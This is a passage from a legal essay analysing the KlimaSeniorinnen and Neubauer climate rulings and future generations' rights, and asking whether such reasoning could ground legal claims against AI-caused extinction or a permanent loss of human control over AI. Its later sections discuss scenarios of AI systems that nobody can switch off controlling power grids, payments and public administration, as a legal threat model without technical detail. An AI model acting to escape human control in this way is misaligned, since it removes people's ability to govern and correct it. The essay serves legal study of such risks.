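The applicants relied on Article 2, the right to life, as well as Article 8. For climate complaints, the Court read Article 2 as requiring a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life that is close enough in place and time to the person complaining (para. 513). It doubted whether Switzerland's shortcomings had such grave consequences and unanimously declined to decide whether Article 2 applied. Because the state's duties under the two articles are largely the same, examining the association's complaint under Article 8 alone made little difference to what Switzerland had to do.

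Article 8 is easier to engage than Article 2. Since the 1990s the Court has applied Article 8 to pollution that spoils people's homes or daily lives without endangering their health, and it covers sufficiently severe risks as well as actual harm. In this case the Court read it as including a right to effective protection by the state from serious adverse effects of climate change on "life, health, well-being and quality of life" (para. 519). The choice of article leaves a gap in any argument from this case to extinction, because sixteen judges found that a state had violated rights over a long-term danger to large numbers of people without deciding that it threatened anybody's life in the sense of Article 2.

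### What a state must do, and what Switzerland had not done

The Court gives states some room in how they meet their duties, which it calls the margin of appreciation. It left them little room to decide whether to combat climate change and what overall goals to set, but a lot to choose the means, such as a tax or a ban (para. 543). It limited their room on whether to act and what goals to set because the harm is grave and may be irreversible, because governments had a poor record, and because there was general agreement on what was at stake and the states had already committed themselves to carbon neutrality. The last reason has no equivalent for AI, where no treaty sets a goal like the one in the Paris Agreement.

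The Court acknowledged that "in the longer term, climate change poses existential risks for humankind", but added that fighting it also involves conflicts in the short term, and that weighing them still belongs to democratic decision-making under the supervision of judges (para. 421).

A state's primary duty is to adopt and apply rules that can mitigate the present and future effects of climate change. These rules should bring the state to net neutrality within roughly three decades. Paragraph 550 of the judgment lists five points that the Court will examine. The Court normally judges them together, so failing on one is not automatically a violation.

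| Did the authorities have due regard to the need to... | Position in Switzerland in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| set a timeline for carbon neutrality and a remaining carbon budget, or quantify future emissions in an equivalent way? | A Climate Act aimed at net zero by 2050 but was not yet in force. There was no budget or equivalent. |
| set intermediate targets and pathways? | Targets existed up to 2024 and from 2031. There were none for 2025 to 2030. |
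| show that they were meeting the targets? | The target for 2020 was a cut of 20%. The average cut from 2013 to 2020 was about 11%. |
| keep the targets up to date with the best evidence? | The Court made no separate finding, but noted that a government assessment had found the 20% target insufficient as early as 2009. |
| act in good time and consistently? | Voters rejected a revised law in 2021. The Climate Act left concrete measures to be proposed later, "in good time". |

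On the first point, the government argued that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget. The Court was not persuaded, and cited the passages in *Neubauer* where the German judges rejected the same argument. The association had calculated that, on an equal share per person, Switzerland could emit another 0.44 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and that under its planned cuts it would use this up by around 2034. The Court noted this estimate but did not rule on the correct figure. It found a violation because Switzerland had not tried to quantify a limit on its emissions, and because of the other gaps, so it did not need to find that Switzerland's emissions exceeded a limit.

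The government also argued in its defence that voters in the referendum had rejected the proposed means and not the goal. The Court rejected this defence because, however a country organises its legislation, there had been a gap in the law after the vote (para. 561).

The most striking difference from the German judgment concerns adaptation. The German judges found no breach of the duty to protect, partly because dykes and better-designed cities might keep people safe. The Strasbourg court held that adaptation must supplement emissions cuts and cannot replace them, so once it had found the Swiss rules on emissions inadequate, it saw no need to examine adaptation (para. 555). Yet the four women's individual complaints failed partly because adaptation measures, such as air conditioning, were available.

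### Sharing burdens between generations

Fairness between generations comes up throughout the judgment. Its legal function is limited, though, and it differs from one passage to another.

In paragraph 420, the Court said that the Convention obliges states only towards people who are alive and within their jurisdiction. It then observed that future generations will probably bear an increasingly severe burden from present failures and cannot take part in present decisions. Short-term interests may therefore prevail in politics at the expense of sustainable policy, which gives judges an added justification for reviewing what governments do. The interests of future people thus help to explain why a court may intervene, although the claim belongs to someone living.

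The argument returns in the discussion of standing, where the Court said collective action may be one of the only ways for people at a "distinct representational disadvantage" to be heard (para. 489). Finally, it affects states' duties, as they must act immediately and set adequate intermediate goals "to avoid a disproportionate burden on future generations" (para. 549). This is the closest the Court came to *Neubauer*, and much of the case against Switzerland's lack of targets for 2025 to 2030 rests on it. The University of Auckland's *What does the European Court of Human Rights’ KlimaSeniorinnen judgment mean for future generations?* points out that the wording echoes the German order, under which one generation must not "unilaterally offload" the burden of reducing emissions onto the next.

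A contributor to Verfassungsblog adds that no last-minute technology is likely to bring about the social changes needed to reach net-zero emissions, so inaction now may irreversibly undermine the rights of later generations.

However, the Court based its Article 8 reasoning on the duty to protect people from the effects of warming, not on the German theory that present law interferes in advance with future freedom. Germanwatch, Greenpeace Germany and Scientists for Future had put that theory to the Court as one of four ways of constructing an interference (para. 408). Völkerrechtsblog's *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' Rights* (2024) similarly reads the judgment as a move towards positive duties to share burdens proportionately, not as recognition that future generations have rights. The Strasbourg argument requires only a serious danger that the state can help to reduce, whereas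 the German argument requires a future legal obligation that will force the state to restrict people. The Strasbourg argument is therefore the simpler model for extinction, which could happen without any later law imposing it.

### Judge Eicke's objections

Tim Eicke, the British judge, was the only one to vote against finding a violation of Article 8. He agreed with his colleagues about the dangers of climate change and thought action was overdue, but he did not think the Convention gave the Court this role.

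He argued that the majority had created a new right. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Court belongs, had repeatedly proposed adding a right to a healthy environment to the Convention, and the member states had not agreed. Under its own case law, the Court cannot use interpretation to add a right that states deliberately left out. The majority answered that it was protecting people from serious effects on their lives and health, as it had in pollution cases for decades, rather than protecting the environment as such, and that it was reading the Convention, as usual, in the light of present conditions. This answers the charge of inventing an environmental right, but it does less to show that a duty to help stabilise the global climate is a modest extension of a duty to control pollution from a local steelworks. The majority itself described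 the issues as unprecedented.

Eicke also pointed out that the Convention has nothing like Article 20a of the German Basic Law, which expressly mentions future generations. In his view, this ruled out any enforceable obligation to combat future risks for people who were not before the Court, or even for the applicants themselves. His objection also applies to combining the two judgments into a single European principle, because the German order relied heavily on Article 20a.

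Eicke's criticism of the rules on standing was sharper. He accepted that the Court may relax the victim requirement when important rights would otherwise go unprotected. But the four women had failed for lack of evidence, and the majority had never said that every individual would fail, so the Court could have declared the complaints inadmissible and waited for a better case. Instead it kept a strict test for individuals and let an association sue without meeting it, which he called "the worst of both worlds" and effectively an *actio popularis*. The majority insisted that its conditions prevented this, but Eicke seems to be right on this point. The conditions limit which organisations can sue, but they hardly limit what an organisation can complain about, since it may act for people who are not its members and who would not count as victims themselves.

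The rest of his opinion was about competence and democracy. Switzerland's latest report under the UN climate treaties ran to 297 pages, and 21 specialists had reviewed an earlier submission. The Court had no comparable expertise, and he feared that litigation would distract governments and slow them down. He was also uneasy that the majority had relied in part on the result of a popular vote. The majority held that judges complement democratic decisions without replacing them, and that democracy "cannot be reduced to the will of the majority" in disregard of the rule of law (para. 412). In *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, Eckes (2025) goes further, arguing that the ruling strengthened participation and deliberation in national democracy by giving associations standing, reducing states' discretion over their climate goals and making them quantify their fair share.

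The worry about the court's competence had limited force in this case, because a court can tell that a state has no carbon budget without using a climate model. It would have more force if a state adopted a budget and the claimants argued that it was too generous. The proceedings since then have concerned a similar dispute.

### What has happened since 2024

The Court ordered Switzerland to pay €80,000 in costs but let it choose which climate measures to take. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, monitors whether Switzerland carries out the judgment.

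Switzerland initially resisted the judgment. In June 2024 both chambers of parliament declared that the country already met its requirements, and in August the government agreed and criticised the extension of standing to associations. A revised CO2 Act came into force in January 2025 and filled the gap for the years up to 2030. Switzerland then defended its record in a report to the Committee. According to Greenpeace Switzerland, KlimaSeniorinnen and a coalition of organisations each submitted replies.

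The Committee has examined the case at least twice. Its March 2025 decision, the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), did not end the supervision, and according to Greenpeace Switzerland the country still had to prove that its policy was in line with the 1.5°C limit. After the second decision, on 17 September 2025, KlimaSeniorinnen and Greenpeace Switzerland's *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen-Judgement* (2025) reported that Switzerland remained under supervision and had still not credibly produced a CO2 budget compatible with 1.5°C. Both accounts come from the campaigners. KlimaSeniorinnen was still pressing its case in January 2026, nearly two years after winning, when it sent the Committee its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026).

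The Court has since applied the judgment to oil and gas exploration in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided on 28 October 2025. Young activists and two environmental organisations challenged exploration licences in the Barents Sea because Norway had postponed a full assessment of the climate effects until companies applied to start production. The Court held that the organisations had standing but the individuals again did not, and it unanimously found no violation of Article 8. But it also held that a state must assess the climate effects before it permits production, in good faith and on the best available science, and must include the emissions from burning the oil and gas abroad. This duty does not depend on a carbon budget. It requires the state to find out what a hazardous project may do while it can still refuse permission, and the same could be required of a government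 deciding whether a company may train or release a dangerous AI system.

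## Can people not yet born hold rights that extinction would violate?

In *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court noted that the complainants were relying on their own rights and not speaking for unborn persons or future generations, "neither of whom enjoy subjective fundamental rights" (para. 109). If other courts agree, only living people can bring a rights claim over extinction, and the people who would have lived afterward do not count in the legal argument, however many there might have been.

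The judges' reason was that future generations do not yet exist. But the state's duty to protect life and health extends into the future and can require the state to protect future generations, particularly where a process is irreversible (para. 146). Because nobody holds a right corresponding to this duty to future generations, the duty is purely objective, and nobody can sue over a breach of it alone.

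The judges derived this duty from the guarantee of life and physical integrity in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, and not only from the environmental clause, Article 20a. Article 20a protects the natural conditions for life, so it is a poor fit for an AI system that could kill everyone and leave the forests and rivers as they were. Article 2(2) is not limited to environmental harm, and the court had already applied it to nuclear energy and chemical weapons.

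### Texts that go further than the German court

The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) make the boldest claim for the unborn. They state that future generations are already "legally entitled to human rights", and that states must respect, protect and fulfil those rights as they do for the living. Seven human rights specialists, chaired by Sandy Liebenberg, drafted the Principles after nearly six years of consultation. The Principles point out that no human rights instrument limits rights to the present, and conclude that the "human family" of the Universal Declaration includes people still to come. They also rely on the many treaties, constitutions and legal traditions that recognise obligations towards posterity.

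The lack of a time limit in the 1948 Universal Declaration is weak evidence that future people hold rights. Its drafters may have set no limit because they assumed that a right needs a living holder, and its first article begins "All human beings are born free and equal". The argument from existing obligations is stronger, but a state can owe a duty concerning future people without those people holding a right, as the German court decided.

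The Maastricht Principles list developing or using AI systems "that threaten the full enjoyment of human rights of future generations" as a violation, alongside developing weapons of mass destruction (Principle 17). A state would also be at fault if it failed to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to those rights (Principle 19). On these terms, a dangerous AI project could violate rights before it harmed anyone.

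The Maastricht Principles are not binding. Maastricht University describes them as an expert opinion, which more than 75 organisations, experts and scientists have endorsed. The drafters say that the Principles both consolidate the law and offer a "progressive interpretation and development" of it, so a given principle may not yet be law. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the support for each principle in some 250 pages.

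Governments have been more careful. In September 2024, heads of state and government adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), in which they repeatedly promise to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations but never say that future generations have rights. The wording was probably deliberate, because eight months earlier the UN Chief Executives Board (2024), which coordinates the UN's agencies, had published a guide to duties towards the future with a whole part on rights. The Declaration is a political commitment that no court can enforce. Its signatories promised to mitigate the risks of emerging technologies, but they only "take note" of a proposal to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations. The General Assembly will review progress in its 83rd session, which begins in 2028.

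Two international courts addressed the question in 2025. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *The Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), advisory opinion OC-32/25, covers what states must do to safeguard children and future generations, according to *Opinión Consultiva 32*, a summary by the environmental law organisation AIDA. The court had already included future generations in the right to a healthy environment in its opinion AO-23/17, according to a contributor to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *The Right to a Healthy Environment as a Catalyst* (2025) adds that the 2025 opinion describes the climate emergency as an existential threat to the future of humankind. However, the judges identified the right to a healthy environment as the main right affected, and a right of humankind to continue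 would be a different right.

An advisory opinion answers a legal question without ordering anyone to do anything. AIDA says OC-32/25 has "authoritative interpretive value" for every member of the Organization of American States. The Inter-American Court claims less in its own summary, where it asks all members to consider its interpretation. The United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based, is a member but has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The opinion has no formal authority over European states.

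The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, delivered its climate opinion on 23 July 2025. According to Opinio Juris, paragraph 156 treats intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, as a responsibility to preserve the conditions for a dignified life and pass them on to those who do not yet exist. This responsibility of the living falls short of a right held by the unborn. The opinion is also advisory, though national courts tend to take the ICJ's views on international law seriously.

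Only the Maastricht Principles, whose drafters had no power to make law, state without qualification that people not yet born hold human rights of every kind. States and courts have instead supported duties towards these people and the weighing of their interests.

### Whether courts need such rights

Luísa Netto, a constitutional lawyer at Leiden University, thinks courts should leave the matter there. In her Völkerrechtsblog essay on the Swiss case, she asks how a court would decide who the future right-holders are, which rights they hold today, who may speak for them, and what happens when their rights conflict with those of living people. In a 2026 article, she calls the category "legally vague, conceptually unstable, and epistemically indeterminate". She also fears that concern for abstract future people will draw attention away from living people whose rights states already neglect,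 especially children.

Netto also argues that climate claimants have won without these rights. The claimants in *Urgenda* invoked the rights of future generations, but in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court found the danger to current residents sufficient and based the state's duty on their rights to life and to private and family life. *KlimaSeniorinnen* followed the same pattern, as did *Neubauer*, which also relied on objective duties. She concludes that constitutions already contain the tools for protecting the future.

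Some of her objections about vagueness are stronger than others. The problem of representation looks solvable, since the Strasbourg judges let an association act for people without having to name them, and the Maastricht Principles suggest guardians, ombudspersons and reserved seats in parliament. It is harder to say which rights people hold before anyone knows how they will live. The cases show that claimants do not need to rely on the rights of the unborn when living people are also in danger, but they cannot show that the law covers a danger that begins only after everyone now alive has died.

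### The non-identity problem

A philosophical difficulty also arises because present decisions affect who will be born as well as how they will live. Derek Parfit made this non-identity problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose that in 2030 a government expands a coal mine instead of closing it. Two engineers who move there for work fall in love, and in 2035 they have a daughter, Mara. By 2070 the warming to which the mine contributed has made summers in Mara's town dangerous. If the government had closed the mine, her parents would not have met. Even if they had met elsewhere, they would have conceived a child at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm, and that child would not have been Mara. So although Mara seems to have a grievance against the government of 2030, its decision did not make her worse off as long as her life is worth living, because she would not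 have existed without it.

A single mine changes who is born in only a few cases, but a national energy policy changes where millions of people work and whom they meet, so after several generations hardly anyone alive would have been born under a different policy. If harming a person means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, a policy that ruins the climate harms almost none of the people born long afterwards. Parfit still thought such a policy was wrong, and he looked for moral principles that do not depend on finding a particular victim.

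Human rights offer another answer to this problem, because many of them guarantee a minimum that does not depend on comparing a person's situation with an alternative. A man whose parents met as forced labourers owes his existence to forced labour, yet he still has a right not to be enslaved. Likewise, Mara can say she lacks the safety everyone is owed, whatever would have happened in a world without her. The complainants in *Neubauer* did not need this argument because they were born before the Act they challenged.

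### Why extinction is harder than climate harm

The reply works for climate harm because Mara exists and her life falls below a minimum. The doubt in her case was whether anyone had harmed her. Extinction is plainly a catastrophe, but the people who would otherwise have been born later never exist to suffer it.

Principle 1 of the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", and the UN Declaration similarly refers to generations "who will inherit this planet". Suppose an AI system kills everyone in 2060. A boy born in 2045 fits the definition because he does not exist today but will, and his death at fifteen will violate his right to life. A woman who would otherwise have been born in 2075 does not fit it. Because of the extinction she never exists, so it cannot violate a right of hers.

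This leads to a strange ranking of disasters. A catastrophe that left ten thousand survivors, whose descendants lived in misery for centuries, would violate the rights of a great many future people, while one that left no survivors would violate only the rights of people alive at the time. A government that cared only about the rights of future generations would then have a reason to prefer extinction.

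The drafters could have avoided the ranking by giving rights to everyone who might exist, but then every couple who decided against another child would be denying someone a right to be born, and the number of possible people is unlimited. Principle 4 therefore rules out any right of embryos or fetuses to be born, any obligation to give birth, and any use of the text to restrict contraception or abortion.

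A defender of the Principles could turn to Principle 9, which calls for a strong precautionary approach when conduct threatens irreparable harm to "the Earth's ability to sustain human life". A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous project cannot know whether there will be people in 2075, so it should act as if there will be. This is sensible, and it makes the duty apply when the decision is made. But it protects those people only against damage they would live to suffer. If humanity goes extinct, the violation under the drafters' definition is the killing of people who existed, and the absence of everyone after them does not count.

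### Where the wrong might lie instead

The simplest answer is that extinction would violate the rights of everyone alive when it happens. The German judges came close to this when they considered whether the constitution guarantees an ecological minimum standard of living. They held that existing fundamental rights oblige the state to avert environmental threats of "catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions" (paras. 114 and 115). They found no breach because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law. But living people could invoke this obligation, and it would be odd if it covered a catastrophe of that scale caused by pollution but not one caused by AI.

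Counting only the rights of living people leaves out the end of humanity itself. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because the third also destroys the whole of the future. Counting only the rights of the living gives the opposite result. With about 8.2 billion people alive, killing 99% violates about 8.1 billion people's right to life, and killing the last 1% adds about 80 million, so extinction counts as slightly worse than near-extinction.

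An objective duty, which the state owes to nobody in particular, could fill this gap if it required that there be people after us. The German order can be read that way, but its wording mostly supports a conditional duty to leave future generations a livable world if there are any. It refers to leaving nature so that those who come later are not forced into "radical abstinence" (para. 193), which assumes that they will come. The ICJ's idea of passing on the conditions for a dignified life likewise assumes that somebody will be there to receive them.

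If the duty to protect future generations is read as unconditional, the state must also not let humanity die out. No court appears to have said so. The inference still has some force, because the duty would be odd if a state could comply by ensuring that there were no future generations. It would not oblige anyone to have children, since a state can be required to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone without having any say over family size.

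The duty to posterity would also be hard to enforce. The *Neubauer* complainants could invoke Article 20a only because the Climate Change Act itself restricted their freedom. A person who complains that the state did not stop a private developer could not point to such a restriction. She would have to rely on the state's duty to protect her own life, and courts usually review compliance with that duty leniently. The duty to posterity could at most strengthen her claim.

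Humanity, or each of the world's peoples, might also hold the right collectively. This would solve the problem of the missing victim, because a people already exists and continues while its members change. Today's Icelanders could object to the end of the Icelandic people without speaking for any unborn Icelander. The Maastricht Principles include "groups and Peoples" among future generations and describe humanity as an unbroken continuum. An older precedent is the UN General Assembly's 1946 statement that genocide is a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups.

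Genocide, however, requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and an AI developer that takes a reckless risk has no such intent. International law does recognise rights of peoples, above all self-determination, but governments usually speak for them, and here the complaint would often be against the people's own government. No body could sue on behalf of humanity as a whole. For now, this answer is more useful for explaining why extinction is a distinct wrong than for bringing a claim.

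### How the date of the catastrophe changes the argument

How much these difficulties matter depends on when the catastrophe would happen. If it came in 2035, most people alive today would die in it. If it came in 2090, the victims would include many of today's children, who could point to harm within their own lifetimes, as the German complainants did. A catastrophe in 2160 would kill practically no one alive now, and an argument against it would depend on an objective duty or on rights that most courts do not recognise.

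People who warn that AI could cause extinction usually have years or decades in mind, whereas some of the worst effects of warming, such as a rise of several metres in sea level, would unfold over centuries. In this respect the argument about AI extinction is easier than the one about climate change, if the risk is real, because it can rest on the people already alive. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 8.2 million deaths on average, and a government that would not act to prevent that is unlikely to act because future generations are counted too.

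Future generations still matter when living people are willing to take the risk. A woman of eighty who hopes that advanced AI will cure her illness might accept odds that would appal her grandchildren, and a majority of voters might agree with her. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that Article 20a limits what a majority may decide because politics follows election cycles and future generations "naturally have no voice of their own" (para. 206). The Maastricht Principles go further and treat valuing future lives less than present ones as discrimination (Principle 6). Even without considering future generations, a majority could not simply consent for everyone, because living people who reject the risk have rights too. But considering future generations may lead judges to give less weight to a benefit that only the present generation would enjoy.

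The claims of the unborn are stronger against a permanent loss of control than against extinction, because people would still be born to make them. A girl born in 2080, into a society where systems that nobody can switch off control the power grids and payment networks, would exist and could complain. She might owe her existence to the same technology, since her parents could have met through it, but her right to take part in governing her country would not depend on that. She would be in Mara's position, except that a court that ruled in her favour might be unable to restore what she had lost.

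## Does the German reasoning about future freedom fit a loss of control over AI?

If people permanently lost control of AI systems but nobody died, no one could claim a violation of the right to life. A claimant would have to name another right and show that present law already endangered it. The *Neubauer* order contains two arguments she could try. The first is the advance effect, by which the judges treated future restrictions on freedom as a present problem. The second comes from a short passage on an "ecological minimum standard of living", in which they imagined people who are physically safe but have still lost something the constitution protects.

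### Which rights would people lose?

Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a UN treaty, gives peoples a right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". A people whose power grids and payment networks ran on AI systems that its parliament could not control would have lost much of that freedom. But governments and independence movements have mostly used this right against colonial rule and foreign domination. The Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, does not hear individuals' complaints under Article 1.

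Individuals can rely on Article 25, which entitles every citizen "to take part in the conduct of public affairs", directly or through elected representatives. The Committee reads "public affairs" as covering all of public administration. A tax office run by an AI system that ministers could not correct would probably count, while a private payment network might not.

A loss of control over AI would differ from the ordinary limits on elected governments, though a sceptic could object that elections have never guaranteed voters an effective government. The voters of a small country cannot set the world price of oil, and nobody regards that as a violation of Article 25. But the price of oil only limits what a government can achieve, and ministers still answer to voters for how they use their powers. After a loss of control, nobody who answered to voters would hold those powers. This argument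 is strongest for tasks that the state itself used to perform.

The right to private life becomes relevant when AI systems make decisions about particular people. Suppose a payment system freezes a baker's account by mistake, no official or engineer can make it release the money, and he cannot pay his rent or suppliers. Article 17 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, family and home, and the European Court of Human Rights treats personal autonomy as a principle behind Article 8 of the European Convention. The baker could show that the failure affected him personally, which is hard for someone who complains that her vote no longer matters. But his complaint is about the frozen account. He would have no complaint if the systems never made such mistakes, even though people would still have lost control of them.

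Human dignity is the only ground that would cover a loss of control to AI systems that treated everybody well. Article 1 of the Basic Law protects it, and German judges ask whether the state has reduced a person to a mere object. One can argue that people become objects of a machine's management if it feeds and houses them but never lets them overrule it. However, judges use this guarantee sparingly because nothing can outweigh it. If dignity required human control over a particular system, no benefit in medicine or safety could justify giving up that control.

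The closest thing to an express rule is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, which Woll compares with the EU's AI Act in *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*. The treaty requires states to adopt measures that respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout an AI system's life. This wording fits a loss of control over AI, but it is very general and lets each state choose its measures.

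### The ecological minimum standard of living

Some of the *Neubauer* complainants claimed an ecological minimum, which builds partly on the minimum standard of living that German law guarantees to everyone out of respect for human dignity. Besides food and shelter, that guarantee covers being able to maintain relationships with other people and take part in social, cultural and political life.

The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that money alone could not secure this if climate change had made the environment toxic. It then identified two situations in which the ecological minimum might add something to the rights to life, health and property (para. 114). In the first, adaptation still protects life, health and property "but not the other prerequisites for social, cultural and political life". In the second, the adaptation measures are so extreme that people can no longer interact and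 participate in any meaningful way. An example might be families who survive in sealed, cooled buildings that they can hardly ever leave.

This passage is the closest match in the two climate judgments for a loss of control in which everyone survives. It distinguishes physical safety from participation and accepts that the constitution might protect participation separately. The second situation also has an AI counterpart. If a government could contain runaway AI systems only by shutting down the internet and most payments for years, the containment itself might end ordinary public life.

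Applying this reasoning to a loss of control over AI raises two difficulties. First, the judges described a physically ruined environment, in which social, cultural and political life would all suffer. In a society that had lost control of its AI systems, people could still marry, form choirs and join political parties, and perhaps only political life would have lost its purpose. Second, the existing minimum enables an individual to take part in a common life that already exists, for instance by giving a poor family enough money for a child's school trip. Guaranteeing that political life as a whole still decides anything would go much further.

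The word "ecological" may matter less than it seems, because the underlying minimum comes from human dignity and the principle of the social state, not from Article 20a, the environmental clause. In the court's example, the toxic environment is relevant only because it stops people from taking part. A claimant could argue that another cause with the same effect should count too, although no court has accepted that argument.

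The judges left the matter open because the existing climate law would have satisfied such a right anyway, since it still seemed possible to prevent catastrophic conditions under it (para. 115).

Scholars have mostly read the passage as restrictive. Calliess (2023), in *Der Klimabeschluss des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, considers the court's interpretation very narrow compared with the academic literature. Geiger, in *Die Klimafolgeentscheidungen des BVerfG*, reads it as limiting the right to "apocalyptic" conditions. Calliess and Kirchhof (2025), in *Klimaschutz rote Linien des Rechts*, still put a question mark after the term. A claimant could therefore cite the passage as a possibility the court has not ruled out. Because a modest climate law was enough in 2021, the claimant would also have to explain why existing rules on AI were so empty that catastrophe could no longer be avoided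 within them.

### Losing control and reacting too late

A late response to dangerous AI could harm people in two ways. They might lose control of it for good, or the government might keep control only by imposing drastic emergency measures. The climate case likewise involved both harm from the danger itself and harm from late restrictions. The advance effect concerned only the restrictions, the bans that would follow if the state put off cutting emissions.

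In Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023), the constitutional lawyer Mathias Hong explains the advance effect with the example of a car heading for a cliff, whose driver must brake harder the longer he keeps up speed. In this example the brakes always work, because a parliament can ban petrol cars in 2035 however badly earlier parliaments acted. With AI the brakes might fail, because a law that forbids a system to operate has no effect if nobody can switch the system off.

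The advance effect therefore cannot directly cover a permanent loss of control, because the state does not impose the harm that people would then suffer. It could cover emergency measures that a state takes while it still can, such as closing data centres, confiscating chips, monitoring networks or suspending services that depend on AI. These would restrict property, the choice of occupation and the privacy of communications. Today such measures would burden mainly developers and their customers, but they would burden almost everyone if every hospital and bank relied on the same systems.

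### Testing the advance effect

Geiger finds three conditions for the advance effect in the 2021 order. Science must have established an irreversible danger to something that the constitution protects. The law must have defined the required protection precisely enough for judges to check the measures against it. And if the measures are inadequate, the constitution must later compel the state to restrict freedom. The climate case also implicitly requires a limited quantity that people are using up and a law that allows them to use it up. How certain the danger must be is a separate problem, and it is a serious one for AI.

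A permanent loss of control over AI is irreversible by definition, but most of the steps towards it are not. A tonne of CO2 uses up part of the carbon budget as soon as a factory emits it, whereas a hospital that gives an AI system access to its records can withdraw that access a week later. Many such steps might together become irreversible without anyone recognising it at the time. One exception is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves and that let anyone with enough computing power run it. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them, so a law that allowed the publication of a dangerous model's weights would resemble a law that allows emissions.

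The court's reason for hearing the young complainants early applies well to AI. It accepted their complaints in 2021 because a complaint might be futile by the time the restrictions arrived (para. 130). After a loss of control, a complaint would almost certainly be futile, since judges, like everyone else, would be unable to correct the systems.

In the climate case, later parliaments would have to restrict freedom mainly because of Article 20a. The duty to protect life and health reinforces that obligation. A claimant in an AI case could rely only on the duty to protect, which leaves the choice of means open. A parliament alarmed by AI in 2035 could choose among bans, licences and compulsory shutdown tests, so the constitution would not make any particular restriction inevitable.

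If the danger threatened no lives, the claimant would need another basis, perhaps the principle of democracy in Article 20. That principle is stronger than Article 20a in one respect, because the Basic Law forbids parliament to abolish democracy even by constitutional amendment. But no court seems to have read it as requiring the state to restrain a private technology. Calliess warns that the advance effect becomes boundless if judges detach it from the text of the constitution. He thinks Article 20a is the only text that could support it, because it expressly mentions future generations. This objection would be more serious for AI than for the climate, where Article 20a at least applied.

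The carbon budget is a quantity that people use up, and AI has no counterpart to it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but this threshold applies to each model separately, so training one model does not leave fewer operations for the next. Time is scarce, and the German judges wrote of gaining "critical time" for the transition, but it passes at the same rate whatever the law allows.

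The lack of an AI equivalent to the emissions budget is probably the greatest obstacle, because the court has insisted on a budget since 2021, first in complaints against the federal states' climate laws. In December 2022 it turned away people who demanded a speed limit on motorways. Hong reports for Verfassungsblog that complainants must in principle challenge total permitted emissions, not a single missing measure. A complaint that the law failed to prohibit one company's model would probably fail for the same reason, and nobody has defined a total that a claimant could challenge instead.

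Geiger thinks the court applied this requirement inconsistently. The judges accepted a population-based share for Germany although no law prescribed that method, but refused to divide the German budget among the federal states that way because no law prescribed it. The inconsistency might help a claimant a little, since it shows that the figure can depend partly on value judgments. But somebody must have produced a figure, as the Advisory Council on the Environment did for Germany.

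A parliament could set a similar limit for AI, for example that no more than a fifth of a country's essential services may depend on AI systems without a tested manual alternative. Each new hospital or power station that depended on AI in this way would use up part of the allowance. Judges could then calculate how soon it would run out and ask what parliament had planned for that point. They cannot do this until a legislature adopts such a limit.

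The Climate Change Act set the emissions allowed each year, so the judges could attribute the future restrictions on freedom to the state. AI developers need no such allowance and may build a system because no law forbids it. A complaint that a law is missing falls under the state's duty to protect, and courts review such complaints leniently.

According to Calliess, the judges had already blurred this distinction in 2021. They treated the Act as an interference with freedom, but ordered the legislature to make new rules, which is the normal consequence of breaching the duty to protect. Calliess would have preferred them to apply that duty more strictly. His route looks more promising for AI because it requires neither a permission nor a budget.

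A claimant in Germany would most naturally challenge the EU's AI Act, which sets conditions for the most capable models. This raises another problem, because the Federal Constitutional Court does not in principle review EU law. It could examine Germany's Climate Change Act only because EU law did not fully determine the provisions in dispute. The claimant would need to challenge a decision that the EU had left to Germany, such as how far German public administration should rely on AI.

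### The same safeguards over five years or one

Suppose a hypothetical country has 1,000 hospitals, power stations and payment centres that depend on AI systems their staff could not safely switch off. To restore control, each facility must close for three months while engineers install manual controls and staff learn to use them. The country can do without 100 facilities at a time, and all the work must be finished by the end of 2031.

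| | Work starts in January 2027 | Work starts in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 5 years | 1 year |
| Facilities closed at any time | 50 | 250 |
| Facilities the country can spare | 100 | 100 |
| Shortfall | none | 150 |

Both plans close every facility for the same three months. With the early start, patients and customers can go elsewhere, but with the late start the government has to ration operations, electricity and payments for a year. A patient whose operation was postponed in 2031 could blame the parliaments that did nothing from 2027 onwards. But if she waited until 2031 to sue, she would probably lose, like a climate complainant who waited until the bans arrived.

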